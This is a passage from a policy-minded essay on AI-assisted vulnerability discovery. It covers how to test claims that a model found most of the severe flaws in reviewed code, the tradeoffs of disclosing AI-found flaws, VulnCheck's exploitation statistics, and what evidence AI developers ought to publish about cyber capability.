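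This estimate is an expert's judgement, and Chauvin acknowledges that some severe flaws are hard to spot, including race conditions, code that uses memory after releasing it, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, about which Chauvin is least sure. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December don't contradict the estimate, because they are in the mathematics and not in the code that Mythos Preview reviewed. But they show that a nearly complete search of the code can leave serious problems elsewhere.

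Anthropic could test the estimate with flaws that other people find. Each time an outsider reports a severe flaw in the reviewed code, or an attacker exploits one, Anthropic could check whether the flaw was already on its confidential list. The test should count only flaws that were in the code when the model reviewed it and were still unfixed when the outsider found them. If Chauvin is right, about three quarters of these flaws should already be on the list.

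With 40 such flaws, 30 matches would put the true share between roughly 60% and 86%. The result would probably be too high, because flaws that outsiders find tend to be the easier ones. Flaws that attackers used would be especially useful in the sample, since attackers have reason to look where defenders don't. Anthropic should also count flaws found by earlier models and tools, because the estimate includes them.

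A second test would be to have a newer model search the same version of the code with a larger budget. Suppose Mythos Preview and earlier tools had found 300 severe flaws in that code, and the estimate implies that only about 75 to 130 others remained. If the newer model finds 400 more, the estimate is wrong, provided that independent reviewers confirm the flaws and rate their severity by the same standard. Finding 60 more would be consistent with the estimate, although both models could still be missing the same flaws.

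### Whether to treat AI-found flaws as already public

Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready protects users only if attackers are unlikely to find it in the meantime. Jacob Bachmeyer advised treating AI-found flaws as already public, since other people's models will probably find them too. He was replying to someone who was tempted to give up on secrecy for such flaws altogether. Lang cited the duplicate reports at Red Hat as further support.

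Bagnall, who also saw many duplicates at Samba, nevertheless argued for coordinated repairs. Language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so unskilled attackers can now act soon after either appears. If one supplier ships a repair a week before the others, attackers have a week to use the flaw against the others' customers. Simultaneous repairs therefore matter more than they used to, even if flaws are harder to keep secret in the meantime.

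Bachmeyer's argument is about attackers who can find the flaw themselves, and Bagnall's is about those who need someone else to point it out. Suppose a repair takes ten days and there's a 30% chance that an attacker already knows about the flaw. If the maintainers keep the flaw secret, an attacker could use it for an average of three days. If they publish it at once, the average rises to nearly ten days, allowing for the time it takes to write an exploit.

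Publishing at once is better only if users can protect themselves quickly, such as by switching off the affected feature. In this case, they would need to do so in less than three days. The more likely it is that an attacker already knows about the flaw, the stronger the case for telling users early. Duplicates are therefore a good reason to repair flaws faster and keep them secret for less time, but seldom a reason to publish them before anyone can do something about them.

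Bagnall also doubts that one rule suits every project. Some engineers seem to plan OpenStack upgrades full-time, while their own computers update curl without anyone noticing. A short period of secrecy may work well for curl but leave OpenStack users exposed, because they can't install a fix that quickly.

### What attackers have actually exploited

By mid-2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, had evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 published vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. The figure for all vulnerabilities was 1.4% (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). If AI-found flaws were unusually dangerous, one might expect attackers to use them more often than other flaws.

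With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-found flaws could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The two percentages also measure different things. VulnCheck calculated the overall figure by dividing the 495 flaws newly known to be exploited by the number of flaws published in those six months, though many of the 495 had been published years earlier. Only about 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, or around 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 published. A fair comparison would follow AI-found flaws and other flaws of the same age for the same length of time.

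The figures also depend on which flaws attackers chose to exploit, so they are very weak evidence of how hard the flaws were to find. Attackers want flaws that are easy to exploit and expose many valuable machines. A third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and most of those were in add-ons for WordPress. An attacker would choose a trivial mistake in a popular add-on over a subtle one in a program that few people run.

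Repairs further skew these records, because a subtle flaw that defenders fix before anyone else knows about it will look harmless even though it could have done great damage. The sample is also limited to flaws that someone found with AI and then published. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it or credit the model, so the 14 cases are almost entirely about what attackers did with other people's discoveries.

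VulnCheck's data on early exploitation come closer to measuring attackers' own discoveries. In 2025, 28.9% of newly exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published. The share fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, so the data show no sign of a wave of secret AI-found flaws. But the data include only detected attacks, and the share can also fall because attackers are exploiting more old flaws.

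It was also too early to expect much evidence of exploitation. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing began in April, and that OpenAI's Daybreak and a similar Microsoft programme followed in May. For flaws that attackers exploit, the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, so many flaws from these campaigns had barely had time to appear in the data. Microsoft's monthly update in July, after the study period, contained a record 622 vulnerabilities, up from 206 in June.

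VulnCheck concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. It notes that Anthropic's 23,019 reported findings had led to 126 CVE entries, of which attackers had exploited one. The overall exploitation rate for CVEs would predict about two, which suggests that publishing these flaws had not caused an unusual number of attacks by mid-2026. These figures don't show whether the model would be dangerous in an attacker's hands, because hardly any attackers had it.

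### What evaluators should publish

Developers often report their successes in detail but leave out what outsiders need to interpret them. OpenAI's account of Astra's attacks is better than most because it gives the hours, the maximum number of subagents and the limits on human help. But OpenAI describes two successes from what it calls several evaluations of this kind, and doesn't give the cost or say how many targets Astra failed to break into.

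Schneier and Lie want developers to publish overall performance figures and let independent auditors check them. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review, but a claim about cyber capability doesn't trigger one by itself.

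Most of the missing figures would be of little use to attackers. A developer can publish the number of failed runs, or the share of flaws that a second search also found, without naming a product or describing any of them. If the list of searched code is sensitive, an auditor could check it privately.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. To show that a model is faster, a study needs a fair comparison of speed, but it doesn't have to show that people would never have found the flaws. To show that a model searches more widely, it needs a record of what others had already searched and some evidence that people could have found the flaws if they had looked. To show that a flaw was beyond human reach, it needs much more evidence, including a serious attempt by people to find the flaw.

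The table gives the minimum evidence for claims about discovery. A claim that a model is dangerous also needs evidence of working exploits against up-to-date targets, with a record of any human help.

| Evidence | Faster | Wider | Beyond human reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Cost and time per confirmed flaw for every searcher | Total spending and spending per project | Full cost of the search, including other targets tried |
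| Code searched | The same code for every searcher | List of projects and files, with any known earlier searches | Evidence that experts had examined the flawed code |
| Failed runs | Number of runs, with their time and cost | Projects and files where the model found nothing | Every failed attempt on the flaw and on similar targets |
| False positives | Time that people spent rejecting them | Rate for each project, before and after filtering | Rate before filtering, and independent confirmation of each flaw claimed |
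| Repeated-run overlap | Enough runs to show how much speed varies | At least two full searches of a sample of the code | Enough runs to estimate the model's chance of finding each flaw |
| Older-model controls | Same code, harness and budget | Same code, harness and budget, including neglected projects | Budget raised until new finds level off |
| Blinded human controls | Timed experts on a sample of the code | Experts given a few hours with a sample of the neglected files | Experts given days or weeks, with human-found flaws mixed in |
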